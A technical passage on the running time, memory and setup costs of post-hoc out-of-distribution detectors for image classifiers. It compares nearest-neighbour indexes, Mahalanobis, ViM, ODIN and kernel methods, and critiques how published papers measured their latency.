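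The detector can also search only the training features of the predicted class, which takes about 1,281 comparisons and needs no k-means. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* includes scores of this kind, but its code computes the distances to all classes before discarding most of them, so it doesn't reduce the number of comparisons. Searching a single class requires k to be smaller than the smallest class, and it raises the scores of ID images that the model misclassifies.

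Combining inverted lists with product quantization saves both time and memory. In the index that Johnson and colleagues describe, each entry stores the difference between a vector and the centroid of its list, compressed with product quantization.

An index may not speed up search over a small bank. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* reports no speedup from Faiss on MNIST, so its experiments used exhaustive search.

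### HNSW graphs

HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world) links each stored vector to some of its near neighbours. A search starts at a fixed vector and keeps a list of the vectors it has found closest to the query. It repeatedly takes the closest unexplored vector on the list, computes the query's distance to each vector linked to it, and adds those vectors to the list, dropping the farthest when the list is full. The search ends when it has explored every vector on the list. Upper layers with fewer vectors and longer links help it reach the right region quickly.

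The graph saves time but uses more memory. With 64 four-byte links per vector, the links for ImageNet take up 328 MB on top of the 10.5 GB bank.

HNSW works poorly when k is large, because the candidate list must have room for all k neighbours. With k = 1,000, the search must explore at least 1,000 vectors and may compute up to 64,000 distances, seven times as many as with the inverted lists above. It would compute far fewer distances with k = 10, but an operator who has reduced k to 10 by keeping 1% of the bank has only 12,812 vectors left and hardly needs an index.

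In *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025) score images by the cosine distance from their features to the nearest ImageNet training features, using a small k. The features have length 768 and come from DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels. On an Apple laptop's processor, an HNSW search took 3 milliseconds per image, compared with 50 milliseconds for computing the feature. An exhaustive search would take at least 39 milliseconds to read all 3.9 GB of training features at 100 GB per second.

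They conclude that the search takes a negligible part of the running time. That is true of their pipeline, but DINOv2 is a separate network from the classifier, so the detector also adds the 0.05 seconds that DINOv2 takes. A detector that uses the classifier's own features would add only the search time. Memory is the larger burden. The features take up about 3.8 GB, and additional statistics bring the total to about 8 GB.

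Kazanskii and Kasianov's method accepts an image if it has enough neighbours within a chosen distance, so raising that distance should never reduce the number of accepted images. In practice the number sometimes fell slightly, which they attribute to approximate search and rounding. Plotting the acceptance rate against the distance is a simple way to check similar detectors for the same problem.

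### Milliseconds for billions of images

Sun and colleagues state that approximate search takes milliseconds even with billions of images, citing Johnson and colleagues, who report three large tests on graphics processors from 2015. One test uses SIFT features, which are hand-designed descriptions of image patches, and the other two use features from neural networks.

| Dataset | Stored vectors | Bytes per vector | Processors | Time per query | Neighbours found |
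|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIFT1B | 1 billion | 8 | 1 | 0.018 ms | true nearest among the first 10 for 37.6% of queries |
| DEEP1B | 1 billion | 20 | 4 | 0.013 ms | true nearest in first place for 45.2% of queries |
| YFCC100M | 95 million | 16 to 64 | 4 | about 0.022 ms | more than 80% of the 10 nearest |

The last time comes from dividing 35 minutes by 95 million images, and it includes building the index.

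The claim understates the throughput of these searches, which average hundredths of a millisecond per query. In the tests on a billion vectors, a batch of 10,000 queries took 177 ms for SIFT1B and 133 ms for DEEP1B. The latency of a single query would be higher than the average per query, but far lower than the time for a full batch.

The results also depend on heavy compression. A billion ResNet-50 features would take 8.2 TB, compared with 8 GB for the SIFT1B codes, and with codes that short the search found the true nearest neighbour less than half the time. The speed therefore doesn't apply to the detector that Sun and colleagues tested, which uses exact distances to full 2,048-dimensional features.

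A k of 1,000 would slow these searches further. Johnson and colleagues' routine for selecting the smallest distances fell much further short of the speed that memory bandwidth allows at k = 1,000 than at k = 100. Selection takes little of an exhaustive search's time, but its share grows once an index removes most of the distance calculations.

### Approximate search with OOD inputs

Approximate indexes are usually tested with queries that resemble the stored data, but in a detector they must work on inputs that don't. In *OOD-DiskANN*, Jaiswal, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2022) studied this case for search engines. They tested HNSW, Faiss's inverted lists, and DiskANN, which is a graph index that keeps most of its data on disk. In two of their datasets, the stored vectors came from images and the queries from text.

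All three indexes took about ten times as long or longer for text queries as for image queries to reach the same recall, the share of true neighbours found. A detector normally spends the same search effort on every input, so OOD inputs would lower its recall rather than lengthen its search.

Jaiswal and colleagues attribute the difference to where the neighbours lie. The nearest neighbours of a typical query are close to one another, so they fall into a few lists and link to each other in a graph. Those of an OOD query are scattered over a larger region, so they fall into more lists, and a graph search can stop after finding only some of them. Product quantization also did badly, sometimes leaving the true nearest neighbour out of the ten best candidates.

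Text queries are only a rough model of a detector's OOD inputs, because they come from a different encoder than the stored vectors, whereas a classifier computes the features of ID and OOD images with the same network. How far recall falls will depend on how unusual the inputs are. On a third dataset, where the queries differed little from the stored vectors, the gap was small.

Low recall on OOD inputs does less harm to a detector than to a search engine, because a detector uses only the distance to the k-th neighbour and doesn't have to return the right items. If an input is almost equally far from thousands of training features, missing half of them barely changes that distance. With inverted lists and HNSW, missed neighbours can only increase the distance, which makes an OOD input look more unusual. Recall on ID inputs matters more, because the same error causes false alarms there. Product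 quantization can also make distances too small, so its errors can make an OOD input look more normal.

Jaiswal and colleagues' remedy is to build the index using a sample of OOD queries, about 1% of the size of the bank. Together with their other changes, this reduced average search time by up to 40%. An operator can't collect such a sample of unknown inputs, and even with one, the index would mainly improve searches for inputs like those in the sample. It is more useful to score the ID validation images and some stand-in OOD images with both exact and approximate search and compare the resulting FPR95, because an index can have low recall without making detection worse.

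### Kernel approximation: replacing the bank

The last option keeps no individual training features. A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two vectors, and the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖a − b‖²) falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The setting γ determines how quickly it falls. Computing the kernel between an input and every training feature would take as much work as an exhaustive search. Random Fourier features avoid this by turning each vector into a new one, φ(z), such that ordinary dot products approximate the kernel:

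φ(a) · φ(b) ≈ exp(−γ‖a − b‖²)

*Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) builds φ from M random vectors ω, drawn from a Gaussian distribution whose width depends on γ, and M random angles u between 0 and 2π. Each entry of φ(z) is cos(ω · z + u) multiplied by √(2/M). The random draws don't depend on the training data.

A single stored vector, the average of φ over the training set, can then summarise the whole bank. Its dot product with φ(z) approximates the average similarity of z to all N training features, which estimates how densely the training data surround the input.

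The detector in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) applies PCA to the transformed features. Setup computes their mean and covariance and keeps the q directions in which they vary most. For a new input, the detector transforms the feature, subtracts the mean and projects the result onto these directions. The reconstruction error is the size of what the projection leaves out, and a large error indicates an OOD input. ViM uses a similar residual, but the nonlinear transformation here can fit clusters and other shapes that a flat subspace can't.

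The stored state consists of M × d random numbers, M × q numbers for the directions, the M angles and the mean. With M = 4,096 and q = 2,048, values chosen here for illustration, this comes to 16.8 million numbers, or 67 MB. Scoring takes about 34 million FLOPs, or 0.4% of a forward pass. Neither the stored state nor the scoring computation grows with N, so ten times as many training images would change only the setup.

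For each pair of vectors, the dot product differs from the true kernel value by up to about 1/√M, or 0.016 for M = 4,096. This error is small compared with the kernel value for nearby vectors, but it can exceed the value for distant ones, which may be near zero. If M is too small, the scores and FPR95 change noticeably when the operator draws new random vectors, so repeating the setup with a few different seeds is a good test of whether M is large enough. This test can't detect a poor choice of γ. If the kernel falls too quickly with distance, every new input looks unlike all the training data, and if it falls too slowly, ID and OOD inputs look equally similar to the training data.

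## Setup time and the cost of keeping a detector current

A Mahalanobis detector scores an image in a few million operations, but only after someone has run the training set through the network. Setting up a post-hoc detector can involve up to five steps:

1. Run the training images through the model and collect their features.
2. Fit statistics to the features or store them in a bank.
3. Build a search index.
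4. Tune free settings, such as k or ODIN's ε.
5. Score ID validation images and set the threshold.

Every detector needs the last step. The table shows what comes before it.

| Detectors | Work before setting the threshold | Data for that work |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, maximum logit, energy, GradNorm | none | none |
| GEN, ASH, SCALE, ODIN | choose settings | none with default settings, ID and OOD validation images for a search |
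| ClaFR | decompose the final layer's weights | none |
| ReAct, TriScore | fit a few statistics | ID validation images |
| fDBD | average the features, tabulate distances between weights | training images, or ID validation images as a substitute |
| Mahalanobis, ViM, kernel PCA | extract features, fit statistics | training images |
| Nearest neighbours | extract and store features, choose k, perhaps build an index | training images |

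### The pass over the training set

For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, extracting features from the 1,281,167 training images at 8.2 GFLOPs each takes about 10.5 PFLOPs (a PFLOP is 10¹⁵ operations). The other setup steps take little computation by comparison. The index and coreset rows below use the previous section's settings, with ten rounds of k-means.

| Work | Arithmetic | Share of feature extraction |
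|---|---|---|
| Extracting all features | 10.5 PFLOPs | 100% |
| Accumulating a shared covariance matrix | 10.7 TFLOPs | 0.1% |
| Inverting the 2,048 × 2,048 matrix | about 17 GFLOPs | 0.0002% |
| Fitting kernel PCA with 4,096 random features | about 64 TFLOPs | 0.6% |
| Running k-means for 4,096 inverted lists | about 215 TFLOPs | 2% |
| Selecting a greedy coreset of 1% | about 67 TFLOPs | 0.6% |
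| Running 5,000 validation images for the threshold | 41 TFLOPs | 0.4% |

Accumulating the covariance matrix takes 2d² = 8.4 million FLOPs per image, about a thousandth of the forward pass that produces the feature. Inverting the matrix takes about as much arithmetic as two forward passes. The eigendecomposition that ViM needs takes several times more, but this is still negligible. ClaFR's decomposition of the final layer's weights takes about as much arithmetic as a few forward passes.

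A card that sustains 20 trillion FLOPs per second could extract the features in about nine minutes. The server would have to read and decode about 2,400 images per second to match that speed, so loading the images may well take longer than the arithmetic.

Mahalanobis, ViM and nearest-neighbour detectors can all use the same features, so an operator comparing them can save the features once, in 10.5 GB, and set up all three from that file. An operator setting up only a Mahalanobis detector doesn't need the file, because the software can add each feature to running totals and then discard it.

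### Measured setup times

Gursoy and Mansard timed setup on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, using an H100 graphics processor. The detectors they timed include DICE, which drops the less important weights of the final layer, and CADRef and NCI, which compare features with class statistics.

| Detector | Setup time | Data used |
|---|---|---|
| DICE | 4.3 s | training images |
| Nearest neighbours | 4.5 s | training images |
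| ViM | 6.6 s | training images |
| CADRef | 7.0 s | training images |
| NCI | 7.1 s | training images |
| TriScore | 3.3 s | ID validation images |
| ReAct | 0.9 s | ID validation images |
| MSP, maximum logit, energy, GEN | 0.0 s | none |

The nearest-neighbour detector took 4.5 seconds to set up, two seconds less than ViM, out of a total of 380.4 seconds. It is slow to run, but takes no longer to set up than other detectors that use training features.

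ViM's extra two seconds are probably software overhead. Accumulating a covariance matrix for 50,000 images with features of length 512 takes about 26 GFLOPs, which an H100 can do in a few milliseconds. Such overhead matters less on ImageNet, where running the network takes far more computation.

A detector with a setup time of zero may still need work that the setup column leaves out. PRO, which searches around each input for small changes that lower its OOD score, also has a setup time of 0.0 seconds, but Gursoy and Mansard count the search for its settings in the total instead. ODIN's 0.0 seconds can't include a search for settings like the one Liang and colleagues ran with OOD images, because the baselines had only ID data for setup.

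TriScore's calibration uses at most 5,000 ID images with three views of each, which takes up to 15,000 forward passes, or 1.2% of the work of extracting all ImageNet features. When Gursoy and Mansard redrew the calibration images with five random seeds, the standard deviation of AUROC was at most 0.07 points, so a larger calibration set would help little.

Kazanskii and Kasianov report setup times for all of ImageNet on a laptop that processes one image at a time with DINOv2. They give 0.050 seconds per image for computing features, which comes to 64,000 seconds (17.8 hours) for 1.28 million images, but they report a total of 140,800 seconds (39.1 hours), which implies 0.11 seconds per image. Recording a feature in the database takes 0.005 seconds, which matches the reported total of 6,400 seconds (1.8 hours). By either figure, computing the features takes at least ten times as long as recording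 them.

The same paper lists 0.2 hours of preprocessing for a Mahalanobis detector that used only 15,000 images. At the same speed, the full training set would take about 17.8 hours. The 53.3 hours for energy and 71.4 hours for ODIN are the times for scoring the whole dataset in the evaluation, and neither detector needs that scoring for setup.

Using a subset is still a reasonable way to save time. With a small correction for stability, 15,000 features are enough to estimate a shared covariance matrix of this size. The class means are less accurate, because with 15 images per class each estimated mean is off by about 1/√15, or 26%, of the typical distance between a feature and its class mean.

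### Building a bank or an index

Exhaustive search needs no index training. The nearest-neighbour code in detectors takes a random sample of the features, normalises them and copies them into a flat Faiss index. It draws the sample only after the network has processed all the images, so a smaller bank doesn't shorten feature extraction. Choosing the images first would shorten it, because a 1% bank would then need 12,812 forward passes, or about 105 TFLOPs.

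This shortcut doesn't work for coresets, because the selection compares the features of all the images. Each choice depends on the previous one, so selecting 12,812 features means reading the full bank about 12,812 times. At 1 TB per second, this takes at least 135 seconds, although the arithmetic alone would take only about three.

K-means needs far fewer reads because each round compares all the features with all the centroids at once. It can also run on a sample of the training features, and the index then assigns every stored vector to its nearest centroid.

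Adding a vector to an HNSW graph requires a search for its neighbours. Kazanskii and Kasianov's database uses such a graph, so their 1.8 hours of recording give a rough idea of the time needed on a laptop.

### Tuning can take longer than fitting

OpenOOD, the software for the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, can search for settings automatically, but this is off by default. The search tries every setting in a list on ID and OOD validation images and keeps the one with the best AUROC. For ImageNet, the validation set has 5,000 ID and 1,763 OOD images.

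The lists can be long. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images built on the same software, tries 11 values of k for nearest neighbours and 70 combinations of settings for GEN. If the software reran the network for each combination, tuning GEN on ImageNet would take about 473,000 forward passes. That is 37% of the work of extracting all the training features, which GEN doesn't use.

On a small dataset, tuning a detector can take more forward passes than extracting the training features. *OpenMIBOOD* tries 54 hyperparameter settings for NNGuide, which combines nearest neighbours with the energy score. The CIFAR-10 validation set has 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD images, so 54 runs would take 108,000 forward passes, more than twice the 50,000 needed for the training features.

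Saving intermediate results avoids most of this work. GEN needs only the logits, so one forward pass per image is enough for all 70 combinations. For nearest neighbours, a single search with the largest k also gives the distances for every smaller k. Kazanskii and Kasianov tune a distance limit and a number of neighbours this way. With 241 limits, 1,000 retrieved neighbours and about 7,500 images, they need about 1.8 billion comparisons, which is fewer operations than one forward pass of ResNet-50. ODIN benefits much less because each value of ε requires a new forward pass.

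The OOD images needed for tuning are a harder requirement to meet than the computation. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) shows that the best-performing detectors on the OpenOOD benchmark change with the choice of OOD validation set. Liang and colleagues had the impression that this choice hardly matters, but they tested only ODIN. The 2026 paper proposes tuning with ID data only.

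TriScore chooses its two temperatures without OOD images. It tries four pairs and keeps the one for which the average of its three standardised scores varies least on ID images. This criterion favours weakly correlated scores, which each add information the others lack, but it does not directly measure how well the detector separates ID from OOD images.

Tuning on OOD images can also make a detector look better than it will be in use. In *OpenMIBOOD*, a Mahalanobis detector that combined several layers reached an average AUROC of 96.1% on OOD images similar to the training data, compared with 78.6% for the last layer alone. Its layer weights came from a regression on ID and OOD validation images, and the OOD ones came from the same datasets as the test images. *OpenMIBOOD* attributes much of the detector's success to its sensitivity to changes such as a different scanner. An operator who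 can't collect examples of such changes in advance should expect a smaller advantage.

### When the model changes

Retraining or fine-tuning a network changes the features it computes for the same image. Class means, precision matrices and feature banks from the old weights no longer match, so the operator has to extract the training features again. If the feature length stays the same, the detector will run with the old state and return misleading scores without an error message. Storing an identifier of the model's weights with the detector's state makes this mistake easy to catch.

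For someone who trains the model for 90 epochs (passes through the training set), extracting the features afterwards adds only about 0.4% to the computation. Extraction takes one forward pass per image, while each epoch takes a forward and a backward pass per image, together about three times the work. Saving the features during the last epoch wouldn't give the same result, because the weights are still changing and training usually alters the images with random crops and flips.

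Someone who downloads new versions of a model doesn't have to train it, so feature extraction may be the largest part of the computation needed to update the detector. A detector such as energy or MSP needs only a new threshold, which takes 5,000 forward passes.

If an update changes only the final layer, the stored features remain valid, so nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis detectors can keep their state. ClaFR has to decompose the new weights and fDBD has to recompute its table of distances, but neither needs to extract the training features again.

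### When the training data change

Wang and colleagues argue that detectors that rely on training features need retraining whenever the network changes or the training set grows. This is true when the network's feature layers change, but if the weights stay the same, the operator only has to process the new images. For 100,000 new images, this takes about 0.8 PFLOPs instead of 10.5.

A nearest-neighbour detector appends the new features to its bank, which grows by 819 MB for every 100,000 images added. The operator should raise k in proportion to the bank's size. An inverted-list index can assign each new vector to an existing list, but if the new images differ much from the old ones, some lists become long and slow to search. Running k-means again on the stored features corrects this without passing the images through the network again.

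A Mahalanobis detector can add a new feature z of class c to its statistics exactly. Let n be the number of images in the class including the new one, μ the old class mean, and W the sum that gives the shared covariance matrix when divided by N. The updates are

μ_new = μ + (z − μ) / n

W_new = W + ((n − 1) / n) (z − μ)(z − μ)ᵀ

Adding each new image takes about 8.4 million FLOPs. After adding all the new images, the detector inverts the covariance matrix once and updates its precomputed class terms. It must therefore keep the class counts, the means and either W or the covariance matrix. The covariance matrix that pytorch-ood keeps alongside its inverse is thus useful for updates.

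If an operator adds images of a new class to the detector's statistics without retraining the model, the detector starts to accept images of that class, and the model assigns them to one of its old classes. The operator should therefore add only images from classes the model can recognise, and reset the threshold afterwards.

### Restarting a server

If the operator doesn't save the fitted state, the setup has to be repeated each time the software restarts. The class in pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.knn* extracts the features when the user calls its fitting function. If the user has not chosen a device, it issues a warning and runs on the CPU, which can take hours instead of minutes. It does not produce scores before fitting, so a server that has lost its state fails visibly.

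Loading a saved bank is much faster. A local disk that reads 2 GB per second loads the 10.5 GB in about five seconds, compared with 0.05 seconds for ResNet-50's weights. If 20 servers restart together and share storage that delivers 1 GB per second, loading all the banks takes three and a half minutes. If the detector uses an HNSW graph, saving the graph along with the features avoids having to rebuild it, which could take far longer than loading it.

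The software may also hold more than one copy of the bank. Wang and colleagues report about 20 GiB of storage for the nearest-neighbour detector, almost exactly twice the size of the bank in 32-bit floats. They don't explain the difference, but 64-bit floats or a second copy would account for it. The code in detectors keeps the normalised features in one array and copies them into the Faiss index, so it needs about 21 GB for the full bank. Deleting the array after building the index would halve that.

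## Measuring latency and memory so that results can be compared

Operation counts measure how much work a detector does, but its running time also depends on the program and the machine. Published times for the nearest-neighbour detector imply search speeds that differ by a factor of about 45. Faster hardware explains some of this difference, and the code and the timing method explain much of the rest.

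### A measurement procedure

Measurements should use the same hardware, number format and batch size, and these should be recorded with N, d, C and k. The record should name both the processor that runs the detector and the one that runs the network. They often differ because a flat Faiss index searches on the CPU unless the user moves it to the graphics processor (GPU). The number format matters because a 16-bit bank takes half as long to read as a 32-bit one. In *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*, most nearest-neighbour detectors use 16-bit features, but Trust Score does not, and the paper attributes its longer times to this. Trust Score compares the nearest neighbour in the predicted class with the nearest one outside it.

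The next step is to run the whole pipeline a few dozen times without recording anything. The first runs are slow because the software loads GPU code, reserves memory and, with some settings, tries several algorithms for each convolution. If the first of ten runs takes 500 ms and the others take 7 ms each, the mean is 56 ms. An operator whose servers restart often should record the first run separately, since some user will have to wait for it.

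PyTorch hands operations to the GPU and carries on without waiting for the results, so a clock read straight after the network call may show only how long the handover took. Suppose the handover takes 2 ms and the GPU needs 7 ms. The network then appears to take 2 ms, and the other 5 ms show up in the first later step that needs the result. In a nearest-neighbour detector, that step is often copying the feature to the CPU, so part of the forward pass looks like search time. Synchronising the GPU before each reading of the clock prevents this:

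```python
def run_time(f, x):
    torch.cuda.synchronize()    # finish any earlier work
    start = time.perf_counter()
    f(x)
    torch.cuda.synchronize()    # wait for this work to finish
    return time.perf_counter() - start
```

A comparison should use this function to time the network alone, the detector alone on saved features or logits, and the full path from image to score. A fast score needs its own measurement because it can take less time than the variation between forward passes. If repeated runs of a 7 ms forward pass differ by 0.1 ms, subtraction can't isolate a 0.01 ms score. The full path includes delays that the separate timings miss, such as copying features between processors. ODIN has no part that can run on saved features, so its added time has to be calculated by subtracting the time of an ordinary forward pass from that of the full path. The images should already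 be in memory, because reading and decoding files can take longer than running the network and obscure the detector's time.

A benchmark should measure each detector at batch size 1 and at the batch size that the system will use. The ranking of detectors can differ between the two, because a search has to read the whole bank even for a single image. For the larger batch, the benchmark should report the total time as well as the average per image.

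Some detectors need a batch of images to start. DART, the detector by Lee and colleagues, keeps one average feature for ID inputs and one for OOD inputs at each of several layers. It creates both averages by splitting the first batch into two groups according to softmax confidence, and refines them by splitting each later batch. DART's latency should therefore be measured on batches of the size used in its accuracy tests. The measurement should also cover a long stream of batches, because DART does extra work on some of them to check whether its two averages have swapped.

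A latency benchmark should include at least 1,000 runs at each batch size and report the median and the 99th percentile, which 1% of the runs exceed. If 98 of 100 runs take 10 ms and the other two take 200 ms, the median is 10 ms and the mean is 13.8 ms, and neither shows that one request in 50 takes 200 ms. With 1,000 runs, only ten lie above the 99th percentile, so a service with a strict time limit needs more runs. The mean is still the right basis for calculating throughput.

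Peak memory should be recorded separately from stored state. In the canonicalization paper, a small network for 3D shapes takes up 5.6 MB, but running the energy detector on a batch of 16 raises GPU memory use by 289 MB at its peak. PyTorch's memory counter covers only what PyTorch reserves on the GPU. If Faiss keeps the bank in the server's RAM, the counter doesn't include it, so the operator should also record the memory use of the whole process.

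The same paper gives an example of stored state that a memory count can miss. For the MNIST digits, it lists 18.7 MB for Trust Score, which is the size of the network alone, although Trust Score also needs stored training features. The count covers the model's parameters and buffers, so the Trust Score code probably keeps its features elsewhere.

Two checks can reveal many mistakes. The first is to time MSP and the maximum logit separately. Both add almost nothing to the forward pass, so any difference between their times is a measure of the noise. Processors may slow down as they heat up, so it is fairer to run all the detectors several times in a changing order. The second check is to divide the detector's FLOPs by the processor's peak speed, and to divide the bytes it reads by the memory bandwidth. If the measured time is below either result, the measurement missed some of the work or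 the detector processed several images together.

### ODIN's extra passes in 0.01 milliseconds

Sun and colleagues report the average time per image for several detectors on ImageNet with ResNet-50. The last column of the table gives the arithmetic each detector adds, taken from the earlier sections.

| Detector | Time per image | Added to MSP's time | Added FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 7.04 ms | – | 4,000 |
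| Energy | 7.04 ms | 0.00 ms | 4,000 |
| ODIN | 7.05 ms | 0.01 ms | 16.4 to 24.5 billion |
| Nearest neighbours, 1% of the bank | 7.04 ms | 0.00 ms | 52 million |
| Nearest neighbours, full bank | 10.31 ms | 3.27 ms | 5.2 billion |
| Mahalanobis | 35.83 ms | 28.79 ms | 12.5 million to 8.4 billion |

ODIN's time can't include its backward pass and second forward pass. To do even 16.4 billion FLOPs in 0.01 ms, a processor would have to sustain 1,640 trillion per second, about 80 times the speed of the example card used earlier. Liu and Qin's CIFAR-10 times are much more plausible. ODIN took about 2.5 times as long as MSP on ResNet-18 and 3.5 times as long on a DenseNet, close to the factor of three to four expected from the operation counts.

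Sun and colleagues report the same time, 7.04 ms, in five rows of their results, including rows for networks trained in different ways. Separate measurements rarely agree to a hundredth of a millisecond, so the researchers may have timed the forward pass once and then added the time of each scoring function, which for ODIN might have been only the final softmax. Alternatively, they may have run ODIN with ε = 0. This leaves the image unchanged, so the extra passes are unnecessary and ODIN becomes MSP with a temperature.

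The nearest-neighbour time of 3.27 ms must be an average per image over a batch searched together. Searching for one image at a time would have required reading the 10.5 GB bank in 3.27 ms, or 3.2 TB per second. Even the 80 GB version of Nvidia's A100, a leading data-centre card when the paper appeared in 2022, reads only about 2 TB per second. Sun and colleagues give neither the batch size nor the hardware for these times, so nobody can work out how long a single image would take.

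The paper describes the detector's speed as comparable to that of the baselines. This is true when the detector uses 1% of the bank, but with the full bank it takes 46% longer than MSP. On the network with contrastive training, the detector took 10.47 ms. This differs by 0.16 ms from its time on the network without contrastive training, although the bank is the same size and the search requires the same arithmetic. The difference is 16 times ODIN's supposed overhead of 0.01 ms.

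In the table, the Mahalanobis detector adds nearly nine times as much time as the nearest-neighbour search, although its formula needs only 1/420 of the arithmetic. Code that processes the classes one at a time would explain most of this discrepancy, since it raises the arithmetic to 8.4 GFLOPs. That is still only 1.6 times what the search needs, so the implementation must also have used the hardware less efficiently. These times are therefore a poor reason to choose nearest neighbours over a Mahalanobis detector.

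### Times copied from another paper

Liu and Qin's ImageNet comparison lists 6.81 ms for fDBD and 7.04 ms for MSP (plain softmax confidence), but the two times come from different experiments. According to a footnote, Liu and Qin measured fDBD and ViM themselves, on a Tesla T4 GPU, and took the other results from Sun and colleagues. The 0.23 ms difference therefore does not show that fDBD is faster. When Liu and Qin timed both detectors on CIFAR-10, each took 0.53 ms.

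Mixing sources also distorts the comparison between ViM and nearest neighbours. ViM's time of 9.55 ms is only slightly below the 10.31 ms for nearest neighbours, although ViM adds only about 1/1,200 as much arithmetic. ViM took 2.74 ms longer than fDBD, which ran in the same experiment. The T4 can read ViM's 8.6 MB matrix in about 0.03 ms, so nearly all of the extra time must come from the software, perhaps because part of the calculation ran on the CPU.

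Researchers can reuse accuracy figures from another paper if the model and test images are the same, but times also depend on the machine and the code. Anyone who copies times from another paper should at least time MSP again on the new machine. Doing so here would have shown that fDBD has no speed advantage over MSP.

Liu and Qin's CIFAR-10 times are more useful because they measured all of them on the T4.

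| Detector | ResNet-18 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.53 ms | 0.87 ms |
| fDBD | 0.53 ms | 0.88 ms |
| Energy | 0.53 ms | 0.90 ms |
| ViM | 0.70 ms | 0.95 ms |
| ODIN | 1.34 ms | 3.04 ms |
| Nearest neighbours | 1.95 ms | 1.86 ms |
| Mahalanobis | 2.83 ms | 7.55 ms |

ViM adds 0.17 ms to fDBD's time on ResNet-18. The paper's text gives the increase as 0.70 ms, which is ViM's total time.

The nearest-neighbour search adds 1.42 ms on ResNet-18 and 0.99 ms on the DenseNet. Both banks hold 50,000 vectors, of length 512 for ResNet-18 and 342 for a DenseNet with this depth and growth rate in its usual compressed form. The DenseNet bank is therefore 67% as large as the ResNet-18 bank, and its search takes 70% as long, close to what the formula predicts.

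The search times correspond to about 36 billion FLOPs per second on ResNet-18 and 35 billion on the DenseNet, less than 1% of the T4's peak speed. If the program searched for one image at a time, it read the bank at about 70 GB per second, which is typical of a server's ordinary memory. Either way, the search probably ran on the CPU, so the times are a poor guide to how fast a T4 could do it.

The Mahalanobis row covers more than the distance calculation because Liu and Qin followed the original method, which also alters each image with a gradient and combines the scores of several layers. With ten classes and features of length 512, the distances at the last layer take only about 5 MFLOPs, a tenth of what the search needs. SSD+, a Mahalanobis detector for networks with contrastive training, is a better guide to how long the plain distance takes. It took 1.12 ms on ResNet-18, 0.57 ms more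 than fDBD on a network trained the same way.

### What total run times reveal about code and noise

Gursoy and Mansard report how many seconds each detector took to complete a CIFAR-10 benchmark on an H100 GPU.

| Detector | Total | Total without setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 19.2 s | 19.2 s |
| DICE | 23.5 s | 19.2 s |
| MSP | 25.6 s | 25.6 s |
| Energy | 26.9 s | 26.9 s |
| ODIN | 39.1 s | 39.1 s |
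| SCALE | 40.7 s | 40.7 s |
| TriScore | 65.4 s | 62.1 s |
| GEN | 84.8 s | 84.8 s |
| Nearest neighbours | 380.4 s | 375.9 s |

The maximum logit, MSP and energy all need one forward pass and at most about 40 further operations on the ten logits, but their times range from 19.2 to 26.9 seconds. We can therefore infer little about the methods of two other detectors if their times differ by less than about eight seconds.

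ODIN finished slightly sooner than SCALE, even though SCALE needs no extra passes through the network. ODIN's extra passes should have made the network's share of the time three or four times as long, but its total time is only 1.5 times MSP's. Other work, probably loading images and starting the software, must therefore take up most of a typical run. If ODIN adds the work of two to three forward passes and takes 13.5 seconds longer than MSP, the ordinary forward passes take only about 5 to 7 seconds in all.

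GEN took 59 seconds longer than MSP, although it needs only about 90 operations per image when there are ten classes. The extra time came from the per-batch overhead mentioned earlier. If the nearest-neighbour search had been as slow per operation as GEN, it would have taken more than a year. Gursoy and Mansard describe the whole table as an implementation timing.

The nearest-neighbour total is far outside the noise, but the amount of arithmetic doesn't explain it either. Searching 50,000 features of length 512 takes 51 MFLOPs per image, which the example card used earlier could do for a million images in less than three seconds. The search added about 350 seconds, most likely because Faiss ran it on the CPU.

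Gursoy and Mansard expect the gap between nearest neighbours and TriScore to widen on ImageNet, and the operation counts support this. The nearest-neighbour search adds about 5% to the arithmetic of a forward pass with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 (about 1.1 GFLOPs), and 64% with ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The size of the gap will still depend on the code. The 5.8-fold difference they measured would shrink considerably if the search ran in batches on the GPU.

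### Relative times depend on the baseline

The canonicalization paper reports each detector's time relative to the energy score's, averaged over 50 batches on an RTX 5080. Each measurement covers a complete search for an image's best orientation, which involves scoring many altered copies of the image. The last column below converts the relative times back into milliseconds.

| Dataset | Time with energy | Nearest neighbours relative to energy | Time added |
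|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.89 ms | 1.26 | 0.23 ms |
| EMNIST | 0.90 ms | 1.21 | 0.19 ms |
| TU Berlin | 5.82 ms | 1.06 | 0.35 ms |
| ModelNet10 | 35.84 ms | 1.04 | 1.43 ms |

EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits, TU Berlin contains sketches, and ModelNet10 contains 3D shapes. The relative overhead falls from 26% on MNIST to 4% on ModelNet10, while the added time grows sixfold. Readers could not see this growth from relative times reported without their baselines.

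The 4% overhead on ModelNet10 may be noise. MSP should take about as long as energy, but its relative time in that test is 0.90, which makes it appear 10% faster, so a 4% overhead is too small to detect there. On MNIST, the relative times of MSP, the maximum logit, GEN and the Shannon entropy are all between 0.99 and 1.00, so the 26% overhead is real.

The paper also shows how far FLOPs and running time can diverge on a GPU. One of its detectors uses a Laplace approximation, which draws several random versions of the final layer's weights and combines their predictions. On MNIST, this detector added 3% to the FLOPs but at least 52% to the time, because the code ran the versions one after another. The paper suggests running them in parallel. Its automatic FLOP counter also didn't measure the recurrent network for TU Berlin correctly, so the paper leaves those figures out.

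### Nearest-neighbour times side by side

Wang and colleagues, who developed ClaFR, also timed a nearest-neighbour detector for comparison. The next table sets their result beside the others.

| Source | Hardware | Stored features | Batch size | What the time covers | Nearest neighbours | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | not stated | 1,281,167 × 2,048 | more than 1, inferred | network and detector | 10.31 ms | MSP, 7.04 ms |
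| Liu and Qin | Tesla T4 | 50,000 × 512 | not stated | network and detector | 1.95 ms | MSP, 0.53 ms |
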